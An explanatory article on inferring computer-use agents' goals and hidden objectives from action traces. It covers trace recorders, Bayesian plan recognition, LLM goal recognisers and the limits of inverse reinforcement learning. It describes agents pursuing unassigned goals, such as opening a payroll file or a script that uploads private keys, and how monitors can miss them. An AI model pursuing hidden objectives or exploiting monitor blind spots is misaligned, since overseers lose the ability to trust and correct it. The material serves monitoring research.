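# Inferring the goals and states of computer-use agents from their action traces

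## What an action trace records and what can be asked of it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface by clicking, typing and scrolling. A user describes a task in words, and the agent carries it out on a desktop or in a browser. Each run leaves an action trace, which is an ordered record of low-level events together with whatever the recorder kept of the screen. An event is a single timestamped action, such as a click at a coordinate, a key press or a turn of the scroll wheel. Readers of a trace usually want to know things that no single event shows, such as what the agent was trying to achieve, how far it had got, and whether it was pursuing anything that nobody had asked for.

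Researchers in human–computer interaction have long used logs of people at work to answer similar questions. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines an interaction trace as a logged sequence of actions together with their context, meaning the application and the interface elements involved. Researchers have used such traces to find usability problems and to tell experts from novices, though in an agent's trace the user is a language model.

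### The agent loop

The agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that passes screenshots to the model and turns its outputs into clicks and keystrokes. Google's *Computer use*, the developer documentation for its Gemini models, describes a four-step cycle. The harness sends the model the user's prompt and a screenshot. The model returns an action, such as a click at given x and y coordinates. The harness performs the action, then sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent page for the Claude models, calls this cycle the agent loop. The tool gives the model 17 operations, mostly mouse and keyboard actions, plus a few that only observe the screen or wait.

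An agent can take several actions in each pass through the loop. Claude can return a click, some typing and a request for a screenshot together, which Anthropic calls a "batch action", so several events can follow from one screenshot. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends that the model write code to drive the interface. The code may contain loops and conditions, so one model output can produce many events, and the model writes the instructions for all of them before it sees the effect of the first.

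### An invented run

In the invented run below, a user tells an agent to export the March sheet of budget.xlsx as a PDF. The screen is 1280 by 800 pixels, with the origin at the top left, and the model receives a new screenshot before every action. A folder named Finance holds two workbooks, budget.xlsx and salaries.xlsx, each with one sheet per month.

| Event | Time (s) | Recorded act | Screen just before | What changed |
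|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | double-click (212, 318) | desktop, Finance folder at that point | file list opens |
| 2 | 7.9 | double-click (412, 236) | file list: budget.xlsx at height 212, salaries.xlsx at height 236 | salaries.xlsx opens |
| 3 | 14.6 | click (388, 742) | salaries.xlsx, March tab at that point | March salaries appear |
| 4 | 19.8 | Alt+F4 | salaries.xlsx, March sheet | workbook closes, file list returns |
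| 5 | 24.1 | double-click (412, 212) | file list, as before event 2 | budget.xlsx opens |
| 6 | 30.7 | click (388, 742) | budget.xlsx, March tab at that point | March budget appears |
| 7 | 35.5 | click (186, 74) | budget.xlsx, "Export sheet as PDF" button at that point | save dialog opens |
| 8 | 41.0 | Enter | save dialog, file name filled in | PDF saved |

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, write a record of this kind as

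$$\tau = \{(s_t, u_t, \Delta t_t)\}_{t=1}^{T}$$

where $s_t$ is the screen, $u_t$ the action, $\Delta t_t$ the time elapsed between consecutive actions and $T$ the number of actions. For event 2, $s_2$ is the file list, $u_2$ is the double-click at (412, 236), and 4.7 seconds have passed since event 1. In their account of the loop, the agent takes in $s_t$, updates an internal plan and produces $u_t$, and the environment answers with $s_{t+1}$. The plan has no place in $\tau$. To infer a goal from a trace is to recover something about that plan from the other three quantities.

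### Joining the event to the screen

Very little survives if $s_t$ is missing. Events 3 and 6 are the same act, a click at (388, 742), yet one displays the March salaries and the other the March budget. Events 2 and 5 differ by 24 pixels, and only the file list turns that difference into two files. Keys behave in the same way. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues give the case of Shift+h, which types a capital H in a text field and jumps to a heading when a screen reader is on. They also give the converse: a click on a Save button and Ctrl+S look nothing alike in a log and do the same thing. (Their own labelling scheme, with four levels from raw operations up to goals, exists to bring such cases together.)

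A click's coordinates depend on which part of the system recorded them. A Gemini model gives click coordinates on a 1000 by 1000 grid, so it would issue event 2 as (322, 295), and the harness would convert that to (412, 236). Claude gives them in pixels of the screenshot it received. If the real display measured 2560 by 1600 and the harness had halved the screenshot's width and height, the operating system would receive the same click as (824, 472).

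Whoever builds a trace must also choose which screenshot to pair with each event. *PC Agent* (2024) describes a recorder for people's desktop work that takes screenshots continuously. It stores each action with the screenshot cached about 0.1 seconds earlier, because one taken when the action is detected can show the wrong state. A late capture of event 2 would show salaries.xlsx already open, and the double-click would seem to land on a spreadsheet cell. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) records the screen at ten frames per second and keeps one frame from before each event and one from after. Better timing does not solve the problem for batched actions, because the model chose the second click in a batch before seeing the screen it landed on.

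### Three explanations of one double-click

The agent may have opened salaries.xlsx by misclicking, since the right file sat 24 pixels higher. Anthropic's documentation lists four causes of missed clicks: very small targets, detail lost when the harness shrinks the screenshot, similar elements nearby, and coordinates that the harness applied without rescaling. The last is less likely here, because it would tend to shift every click the same way and event 5 landed where it should. Event 3 is only weak evidence against a misclick. By then the model had received a screenshot of the wrong workbook, but Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes acts as if an action had succeeded without checking the result, and an agent that believed it was in budget.xlsx would click the March tab.

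The agent may also have been searching for the right file. It needed a sheet called March, and either workbook might have contained the one the user meant. It looked in one, found pay figures and left. The task names the file, which makes this explanation less plausible, though agents sometimes look around before choosing a file.

The remaining possibility is that the agent had a goal nobody gave it, which was to look at the salaries. If so, it opened the file on purpose, had the March figures on screen for 5.2 seconds and then did its assigned task.

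All of these fit the same eight events. The 5.2 seconds are of limited help because the harness accounts for part of any interval. Google's sample code, for example, waits for the page to load and then sleeps for one second after every action.

### Where the recorder sits

Evidence that might separate the explanations can exist at one recording point and be absent from another.

The harness log is the fullest record of the model. It can contain the prompt, every screenshot the model received, every action it requested and sometimes its reasons. Google's current models attach a short "intent" to each action, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." If event 2 carried the intent "open budget.xlsx", that would be evidence for a misclick. It would still be the model's own account, and Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, point out that such a record is evidence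 only as far as the agent cooperates. The reasons may also be missing or unreadable. The Claude models that support the current toolset omit their thinking text by default, and Bühler and colleagues note that some providers return reasoning in encrypted form.

The harness does not record what happens below the level of a single action. Bühler and colleagues describe an agent that runs a helper script, which reads private keys and uploads them. The log contains the one command, but not the files that the script read or the hosts that it contacted. Agents that click have the same gap, since Claude typically uses a command line and a text editor alongside the mouse. Requests can also differ from the events that follow. According to OpenAI's guide, a call with the status "completed" is one that the model has finished generating but the harness has yet to execute. One request can also produce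 several events. In Google's sample code, a request to type a word into a field clicks the field, selects everything in it, deletes the selection, types the word and, if the model asked for it, presses Enter. A lower-level recorder would register a deletion that the model never separately requested.

A recorder on the operating system captures that lower stream. Researchers have built such recorders largely to collect human demonstrations. The one in *OpenCUA* (2025) captures mouse and keyboard input and reduces it to clicks, typing, drags and scrolls. It also stores the accessibility tree, a structured list of interface elements that screen readers use, to find the element that a click most likely hit. The tools differ in what they count as one event. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) counts a press and release as a drag once the pointer has moved six pixels, while *Desktop-Delta Bench* merges keystrokes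 within one second into one typing event.

The finished log therefore already contains some interpretation. The Linux collector in *Work2Skill* (2026) matches mouse events to interface elements by their closeness in time, but does not match key presses to elements. Its documentation describes the mouse matches as heuristic and gives no measured accuracy. In a line that reads "clicked salaries.xlsx", the file name may be a guess. Complete accessibility trees would help, but *PC Agent* does not use them because a full crawl takes tens of seconds to minutes.

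Other operating-system recorders log system calls instead of mouse activity. System calls are the requests that programs make to the operating system for files, processes and network access. AgentSpy, built by Bühler and colleagues, records every program started, file accessed and host contacted by the agent or anything it launched. In the invented run, its log would show salaries.xlsx opening at about 7.9 seconds, whatever the agent reported. The log would contain no coordinates, so nothing in it would suggest a near miss. It would probably also show nothing at event 3, because switching sheets in a loaded workbook need not involve the disk. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a semantic gap between an agent's intent and its system-level actions. The volume of system calls is also a problem, which the AgentSight tool handles by following only the agent's process and its descendants.

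A script in a visited web page gives the narrowest view. Lugoloobi and colleagues used one that logs click coordinates, the type of element clicked, scrolls, key presses and page changes, with times in milliseconds. From these logs they could identify which of 14 models was driving the browser with an F1 score of up to 96%, within a single harness. *FP-Agent* (2026) also uses the curvature of the pointer's path and counts of input events. But such a script has no access to the model's text or to anything outside the page. Lugoloobi and colleagues' script also could not detect some page changes, so they recorded those through the browser's automation software. A page script would record nothing of the invented run, because both workbooks are on a local disk.

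A page script also doesn't show what the agent perceived. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that work from screenshots from agents that read the page's underlying structure. A screenshot-based agent may have to scroll before it can choose a button below the visible area, whereas an agent that reads the structure may find the button without scrolling. A site owner who sees a click without a scroll therefore cannot conclude that the agent already knew the page.

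### Goal, sub-goal, run state, hidden objective

The goal of a run is the outcome that the agent's actions are directed at, which may differ from the task the user assigned. A sub-goal is an intermediate outcome that the agent pursues in order to reach the goal. In the invented run, opening the workbook, selecting the March sheet and exporting it are sub-goals. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that divides 305 tasks into 2,814 sub-goals, about nine per task, each of which must be complete before the next can begin. For every step of an agent's run, annotators marked which sub-goal the step targeted, whether that sub-goal was feasible, whether the step advanced it and whether the step completed it.

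Run state is whether the agent is progressing, in error, stuck, recovering or off the task. These labels can be hard to assign even when the whole screen is visible. Wang and colleagues mention a step that adds a function to a program but introduces a bug, which a judge could reasonably mark as progress or as no progress. An agent can also complete its task without staying on it throughout. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 occasionally spent more than 50 steps on actions irrelevant to any sub-goal and still completed all the sub-goals.

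Run state also depends on the goal the observer assumes the agent has. If event 2 was a misclick, the agent is in error at event 3 and recovering at event 4. If the agent wanted to see the salaries, it is making progress towards that goal at event 3 and returns to the assigned task at event 4.

A hidden objective is a goal that an agent pursues without disclosing it and that its user did not assign. If an agent opened salaries.xlsx out of interest and told the user so, its goal would be unassigned but not hidden. A misclick that the agent never mentions does not involve a hidden objective either, because the agent did not make it in pursuit of a goal.

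### Reconstructing a goal and checking a task

Someone who has only the trace, such as the owner of a website, must reconstruct an unknown goal from an open range of possibilities. Without the user's instruction, the eight events fit both "export the March budget as a PDF" and "compare March pay with the March budget, then export the budget".

Someone who knows the assigned task can instead check the actions against it. Bühler and colleagues divide such checks into obligations, which a run should fulfil, and prohibitions, which it must never breach. A single event can establish a breach, but a failed obligation is certain only when the run ends. The invented run fulfils its obligation at event 8, when the PDF appears. It would have breached a rule against opening any other workbook at event 2, but the user's sentence contains no such rule and nobody else wrote one.

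The two kinds of check can give different results for the same run. Bühler and colleagues ran an agent on 77 tasks, three times each with three recent models. The agent used the codex harness, which works by shell commands rather than clicks. The researchers found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of the tasks where all three runs passed the tests of the result.

A flag of this kind marks an action as outside the task but does not explain its purpose. If a monitor flags event 2, it shows that the agent opened a file it did not need, whether through a misclick or to look at the payroll deliberately. To distinguish between these, the monitor has to reconstruct a goal. Knowing the task helps because it supplies one goal that accounts for most of the events, but it cannot establish that this was the agent's only goal.

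## Working from actions to goals with probabilities

The problem of inferring a goal from observed actions predates computer-use agents, and computer scientists call it goal recognition or plan recognition. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, call it planning in reverse. A planner looks for actions that reach a given goal, while a recogniser is given the actions and looks for goals that would explain them.

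### Plan libraries and planners

Early recognisers used a plan library, which lists each goal with the sequences of steps that achieve it. A library for spreadsheet work might list "open the workbook, select the sheet, click the export button, confirm" under exporting a PDF. The recogniser keeps every goal with an entry that fits the observed steps. Kautz and Allen formalised plan recognition in logic in 1986. Their theory lets an observer deduce which larger activities the observed steps could belong to, and reason about all the possible plans without settling on one too early. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, group this theory with other logical approaches, which test whether the behaviour is sufficient or necessary for a goal. Such an approach can leave several possible goals and no way to rank them.

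A library also covers only the routes that somebody wrote down. An agent that makes its PDF through the print menu would not match any entry in the library above. Ramírez and Geffner therefore replaced the library with a domain theory, which describes the starting state and what each action requires and changes. Planning software can then work out the routes. Their 2009 method keeps a goal if at least one of its optimal plans contains the observed actions in order, with gaps allowed. In one of their examples, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", and each word takes at least 14 moves. When the plan has to include the observed moves, only "tray" can still be spelled in 14, so the method rules out the other two words.

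This test doesn't allow for wasted effort. In the invented run, the agent opened salaries.xlsx and closed it again, and no optimal plan for exporting the budget contains those steps. The filter would therefore reject the assigned task even though the agent completed it. Ramírez and Geffner considered the lack of weights a critical limitation and proposed some at the end of their paper.

### Bayes' rule and inverse planning

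Bayes' rule ranks the candidates instead of filtering them. For a goal $G$ and observed actions $O$,

$$P(G\mid O)=\frac{P(O\mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'}P(O\mid G')\,P(G')}$$

The prior, $P(G)$, is the probability the observer gives to goal $G$ before seeing any actions. The likelihood, $P(O\mid G)$, is the probability that an agent with that goal would take the observed actions, $O$. The posterior, $P(G\mid O)$, is the probability of the goal after the observer has seen those actions. The denominator adds up the prior times the likelihood for every candidate goal $G'$, so that the posteriors sum to 1.

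Calculating the likelihood requires a model of how an agent with a given goal behaves. Baker and colleagues assume an agent that plans roughly rationally. Their method, inverse planning, is close to inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward function from behaviour. The agent usually takes the action with the lowest expected cost but sometimes takes a worse one, and a higher value of the parameter β makes worse actions rarer.

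They compared this model with the judgements of sixteen people, who watched animations of a dot moving through simple mazes and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked goals. Some mazes had a solid wall in the middle and others had a wall with a gap. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, viewers rated the goal directly beyond the gap as less likely, because a dot heading there would have taken the shortcut. The same path around a solid wall was not evidence against that goal. Similarly, an observer can infer more from an agent's click in a spreadsheet if they know which quicker routes the agent chose not to take.

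Baker and colleagues tested three versions of the model. The first assumes a single fixed goal and treats any detour as noise, the second lets the goal change along the way, and the third allows a sub-goal before the final goal. Their predictions correlated with the viewers' ratings at 0.82, 0.97 and 0.93 respectively. In a second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged the dot's goal at an earlier point. The correlation was 0.95 for the changing-goal version, but only 0.57 for the fixed-goal version and 0.58 for the sub-goal version. The three versions would explain the visit to salaries.xlsx in the invented run as an error, a temporary change of goal, or a sub-goal, respectively.

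These correlations measure agreement with human observers, not success at finding an agent's true goal. A crude rule, that the dot is heading for whatever it last moved towards, also reached 0.96 and 0.91. The full model did better mainly on paths where the latest move was ambiguous but earlier moves were clear.

### A likelihood from two plans

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), obtain the likelihood from two runs of an ordinary planner. For each candidate goal, the first run finds the cheapest plan that contains the observations, at cost $c(G,O)$. The second finds the cheapest plan that does not contain the full observed sequence, at cost $c(G,\bar O)$. The difference is

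$$D = c(G,O)-c(G,\bar O)$$

They assume that the probability of each alternative falls exponentially with its cost, at a rate set by a positive constant $b$ (β in their notation). This gives

$$\frac{P(O\mid G)}{P(\bar O\mid G)}=e^{-bD}$$

The agent's plan either contains the observations or does not, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and therefore

$$P(O\mid G)=\frac{1}{1+e^{bD}}$$

The likelihood is one half when $D$ is zero. It is higher when $D$ is negative, because the observed actions lie on the more efficient route to the goal, and lower when $D$ is positive, because they are a detour.

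Inferring a goal takes more than checking whether the observed actions lengthen the agent's route to it. Ramírez and Geffner explain why with an agent that can move only horizontally or vertically and begins by moving up. Its possible goals lie above and to the left, directly above, or above and to the right. A shortest route to any of them can begin with a move up. But a shortest route to the left or right goal could also begin sideways, whereas one to the goal directly above could not, so the move up is more likely if the goal is directly above.

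The formula is also approximate because it compares only the best plan that includes the observed action with the best plan that doesn't, ignoring how many plans of each kind there are. Suppose four equally good plans reach a goal and one of them includes the observed action. An agent choosing among them at random would take that action a quarter of the time, but the formula gives one half. Such duplicates are common in software, where a toolbar button, a menu entry and a keyboard shortcut often run the same command.

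Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six simulated domains, giving each possible goal the same prior probability. In one domain, a hacker may break into servers, vandalise them, steal information or combine these attacks, with 15 possible goals on average. When the recogniser was given 10% of the hacker's actions, the true goal was always ranked highest, but an average of 1.8 goals shared that rank. With 50% or more of the actions, the true goal was the only one ranked highest. However, the hacker in these problems always followed an optimal plan. The researchers used less efficient plans in two smaller domains, one with two possible goals and the other with three. With 10% of the actions, the true goal ranked highest or tied for highest in 93% and 88% of problems respectively. With 50% or more, it did so in all of them.

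### The budget export, worked through

Suppose the March sheet of budget.xlsx is open, and the observer sees only event 7, the click on "Export sheet as PDF" that opens the export dialog. The observer considers three goals: exporting the sheet as a PDF, printing it on paper, and emailing the workbook to a colleague. The step counts below are invented.

Exporting takes two steps: clicking the export button and pressing Enter in the dialog. Without the export button it takes four, through the print menu's "save as PDF" option. Printing takes four steps, whether the agent uses the print menu directly or exports the PDF and prints it from the viewer that opens. Emailing takes three steps through the Share button, or five if the agent opens the export dialog first and has to close it.

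With $b = 1$, the calculation comes out as follows.

| Goal | Steps with event 7 | Steps without it | $D$ | Likelihood | Posterior, equal priors | Posterior, priors 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Print | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Email | 5 | 3 | +2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

With equal priors, the posterior is each likelihood divided by their sum, 1.5. After the agent opens the export dialog, exporting is the most likely goal, but printing still has a one-in-three chance. The result depends on $b$, which nobody has measured for this agent. At $b = 0.25$, which describes an agent that often wastes steps, the same counts give 0.41, 0.33 and 0.25, so the observer learns rather little from the click.

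The last column shows the probabilities for an observer who knows that the user asked for an export and expects the agent to comply. Most of the 0.96 in that column comes from what this observer believed before seeing the click.

### How trust in the task can hide another goal

That confidence is reasonable when the agent is doing what the user asked, but it also persists when the evidence favours another goal. Suppose the agent opens the Share pane instead of performing event 7. Let $D$ be −2 for emailing and +2 for the other two goals, so that the evidence favours emailing over exporting as strongly as it previously favoured exporting over emailing. With priors of 0.90 for exporting and 0.05 for each of the other goals, the posterior is still 0.68 for exporting and only 0.28 for emailing. A monitor that reports only the most probable goal would report that the agent is on task.

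The effect is larger for a goal that the observer considers very rare. For event 2, when the agent opened salaries.xlsx, the observer can compare two goals: exporting the March budget, and a hidden goal of looking at the March salaries before exporting the budget. From the file list, exporting takes four steps, or six if the agent also opens and closes salaries.xlsx, so $D$ is 2 and the likelihood of event 2 under the first goal is 0.12. If double-clicking is the only way to open the file, every plan for the hidden goal contains event 2, so the likelihood under that goal is 1. The event therefore favours the hidden goal by a factor of about 8.4.

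An observer who thought that one run in a thousand involved such an objective would now put the probability at 0.8%. Adding event 3, the click that displays the March salaries, raises $D$ for the plain export to 3 and the probability of the hidden objective to about 2%. If the prior is right, about 98 of every 100 such runs are innocent. But a monitor looking for rare and harmful goals cannot wait for one to become the most probable explanation. It has to act on a large shift in the odds or weigh the small probability against the harm. Either way, it will flag many misclicks.

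The prior is hard to justify because nobody has counted how often agents open payroll files out of interest. A prior of 1% instead of 0.1% would have raised the posterior after event 2 to about 8%.

### What goes wrong in a real interface

The worked example began with a complete list of goals, but a computer user could want almost anything. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so a missing goal has a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) identifies generating plausible candidates as the main difficulty in open-ended settings. Its algorithm proposes goals based on cues in the situation, then uses inverse planning to discard those that don't fit the actions. Language models can also write a goal description directly from a screen recording. Both approaches depend on the right goal being among the guesses, and a hidden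 objective seems especially likely to be missed because it is unusual.

 

The example also came with step counts, which no real program supplies. To work them out, a planner needs to know what every action does and which actions are available at each point. Ramírez and Geffner also assume that actions have fixed effects and that the observer knows the full starting state. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) starts without this knowledge and tries to learn the meaning of the actions, the tasks and the procedures together from raw recordings. Screenshots are a poor basis for a planning model because they usually do not encode whether a control is enabled, selected or focused, as *Tactile* (2026) points out. Without knowing whether the export button was active, an observer can't tell whether the agent passed up a shortcut.

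Computing the plans can be slow even with a complete model, because each candidate goal needs two planner runs. On the block-stacking problems, where the candidate goals were 20 words, the optimal planner that Ramírez and Geffner used took 20 to 35 minutes per problem. Another planner took under a minute, but the top-ranked goals it produced included the true one in only 73% of problems, even when every action was observed.

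Agents also make errors that have little to do with the number of extra steps involved. In the calculation for event 2, opening salaries.xlsx by mistake adds two steps, and so would opening and closing a file on the far side of the screen. The formula gives both errors the same likelihood, although a miss of 24 pixels is surely more common. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) describes timing errors, in which an action was correct for the screen the agent based it on but out of date by the time it ran. Like a click chosen in a batch, such an action can suggest a goal the agent never had.

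A model of the particular agent might do better than a planner. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, writes the agent's next action as a draw from a policy,

$$a_t\sim\pi(g,o_t,m_t)$$

where $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ the current screen and $m_t$ whatever the agent has kept in memory. An observer with access to the same model could in principle run it on the recorded screens with each candidate goal and count how often it produces the recorded action. That would capture the model's habits and some of its errors. The observer would still need the memory, which only the harness is likely to hold. And a model instructed to look at salaries may go about it differently from one that does so unasked.

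### Language models as goal recognisers

Language models have already learned a good deal about how people use files, menus and email, so they might make up for the missing planning model. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on standard planning problems, without giving them examples or further training. The domains were Blocks World, in which an agent stacks blocks; Campus, in which it moves between university locations; Driverlog, a delivery problem; and Dock-Worker Robots, which has the longest plans. Each prompt contained a formal description of the domain, the starting state, the candidate goals (about 14 on average) and 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100% of the actions. The model had to score every goal and return the goal or goals with the highest score.

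The comparison method ranks goals by the share of their landmarks that the observer has seen, where a landmark is an action that every plan for a goal must include. This is a different method from the cost-based one. Accuracy is the percentage of problems in which the returned set contained the true goal, so a recogniser can raise it by returning more goals. Precision corrects for this by dividing the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals returned. The table gives averages over all problems in the four domains.

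| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% → 100% of actions | Goals returned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% → 98.8% | 1.3 → 1.2 | 39.4% → 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% → 96.9% | 4.9 → 1.3 | 27.6% → 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% → 78.5% | 4.6 → 1.3 | 14.9% → 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% → 44.8% | 4.1 → 1.8 | 16.4% → 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% → 24.5% | 0.1 → 0.3 | 3.0% → 23.9% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most accurate when little of the plan was visible, but largely because it returned almost five goals, while the landmark method returned one or two. It roughly matched the landmark method when the whole plan was visible. Qwen often returned no answer. GPT-5.4 improved with more evidence but did poorly on long plans, and on Dock-Worker Robots it found the true goal in 54% of problems when given every action, compared with 93% for both GPT-OSS and the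 landmark method.

GPT-4o did almost no better when it saw ten times as many actions. Gusmão and colleagues take this to mean that it relied on its prior knowledge of which goals are likely and failed to take the evidence into account. Its written explanations often contradicted its scores, and it tended to favour the first goal in the list. A monitor that relied on prior knowledge in this way would have a worse version of the trusted-task problem, since even strong evidence of another goal might not change its scores.

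Some of the gap between models may reflect how much reasoning they did. The researchers tried to control for this by having the prompt ask for scores before the explanation, but GPT-OSS still generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-4o generated about 900. Length alone does not explain the results, because Qwen generated more tokens than either. The researchers leave open whether GPT-4o would improve if it reasoned before scoring.

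In one problem, GPT-5.4 was given 30% of the actions and correctly narrowed the possible goals to four, including the true one, but then chose a single wrong goal. In another, it was given the full plan and mistook a completed sequence for an incomplete one. GPT-OSS sometimes made the opposite mistake and treated an intermediate state as the final one. A monitor that made GPT-OSS's mistake in the invented run might stop at event 3 and conclude that the agent's goal was to display the March salaries.

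All of these tests were easier in important ways than inferring goals on a desktop. The models received a short list of possible goals that included the true one, a complete account of what each action does, and action names instead of clicks at coordinates. Gusmão and colleagues also excluded incorrect observations, so the recognisers never had to handle a misrecorded event.

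## What theory says behaviour cannot settle

More traces help an observer infer an agent's goal if the goal is identifiable, meaning that enough data of the kind available would single it out. But if two goals lead to the same actions in every situation the observer sees, the odds between them stay at their prior values, however many traces the observer collects.

### Many rewards behind one behaviour

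Much of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state or step, and the agent tries to maximise the total. A reward that arrives $t$ steps later counts for $\gamma^t$ as much, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The behaviour is given as a policy, a rule that specifies the agent's action in every state. A policy therefore contains more information than a trace, which covers only the states the agent reached.

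Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. In the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ge 0$$

$R$ lists the reward of each state, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and $P_a$ contains the corresponding probabilities for action $a$. The term $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the discounted total reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. The condition therefore holds when the agent could not expect more reward from any state by taking $a$ for one step and then returning to the policy.

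Any constant reward, including zero, always meets this condition. If every step gives a reward of $c$ for ever, the discounted total is $c/(1-\gamma)$ whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal. An agent that was indifferent to everything could have produced the eight events of the invented run, or any other eight. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. That is a sensible way to break the tie, but the behaviour itself provides no evidence for that choice.

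Rewards that do favour some actions over others can be just as hard to tell apart. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, take any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each state, which they call a potential, and add its change to the reward:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$. Over a run, the agent gains each state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, so everything cancels except the starting state's potential. The agent cannot change where it starts, so the same policies remain optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other addition may change which policy is best, unless the observer assumes more about the environment.

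Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for saving the March budget as a PDF and nothing for anything else, with no discounting. Let the potential be 5 whenever salaries.xlsx is open and 0 otherwise, including after the run ends. The altered reward function adds 5 when the agent opens the file and subtracts 5 when it closes the file or finishes with it still open. Every policy's total reward stays the same, so no one could tell from a trace which of the two reward functions the agent has, although someone who read the altered one might think that the agent liked payroll data.

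This kind of ambiguity does little harm to a monitor, since the two rewards never lead to different actions. Ambiguity is more serious when rewards lead to the same actions in the environment where the observer watched the agent but to different actions elsewhere. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, start from the problem that rewards that explain the same demonstrations may produce different policies in a new setting.

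### Separating aims from mistakes

Ng and Russell assumed an optimal agent, but computer-use agents misclick. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the agent is. They describe the agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is a function from rewards to policies that includes the agent's biases and errors as well as its skill. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy and environment, so that a shortage of data doesn't limit the inference.

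Even this observer cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this with an argument they call trivial. For any policy, there is a planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it is given, so every reward function is compatible with the policy. In the invented run, the agent may want the export and sometimes click 24 pixels too low, or it may want to see the salaries and click accurately. It may even want to keep the March budget in the workbook and always choose the worst available action for that purpose.

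Nobody would believe the last of these, and an obvious reason to reject it is that it seems needlessly complicated. The main result of the paper is that simplicity does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that describes them both, which is known as Kolmogorov complexity. Given any pair that fits, a short extra piece of code computes the policy by applying the planner to the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But some useless pairs are hardly more complex than the policy either:

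- a reward of zero, with a planner that always returns the observed policy;
- a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
- the same reward with its sign reversed, and a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These planner-reward pairs only restate what the agent does, yet a preference for simplicity ranks them at or near the top. If the agent actually wants $R$ and pursues it with planner $p$, an agent that wants $-R$ but uses $p$ to pursue the opposite of what it wants would also behave identically, and describing it takes only a little more code.

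The argument depends on an assumption about the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name and every other pair takes pages to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation and finding a maximum are short. They acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

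They also claim that the true pair is markedly more complex than the useless ones, so choosing the simplest pair would give the wrong answer. This is a conjecture, which they support with observations about people. Human biases take many parameters to describe. For example, an irrelevant number can change what someone will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently. A computer-use agent's errors might be simpler to describe, for instance as a miss rate that depends on the target's size. Even then, the sign reversal would remain a problem, because it does not depend on the conjecture.

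Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share some of these already, since they often agree about each other's motives. An observer of a computer-use agent would need them too. Suppose the observer tests the misclick explanation by counting how often the agent misses small targets when nothing interesting lies beside them. Even this count depends on a very reasonable assumption about the agent's goal, because to call a click a miss, the observer has to assume that the agent wanted to hit the target.

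### What an observer can assume about errors

One reply is to specify exactly how the agent errs. The formula for goal probabilities in the previous section did this with the constant $b$, which made costlier plans less likely. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that in the related maximum-entropy models it studies, a constant reward can no longer explain purposeful behaviour, because an agent with nothing to gain would act at random. For agents of this kind, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the agent pursue it under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments.

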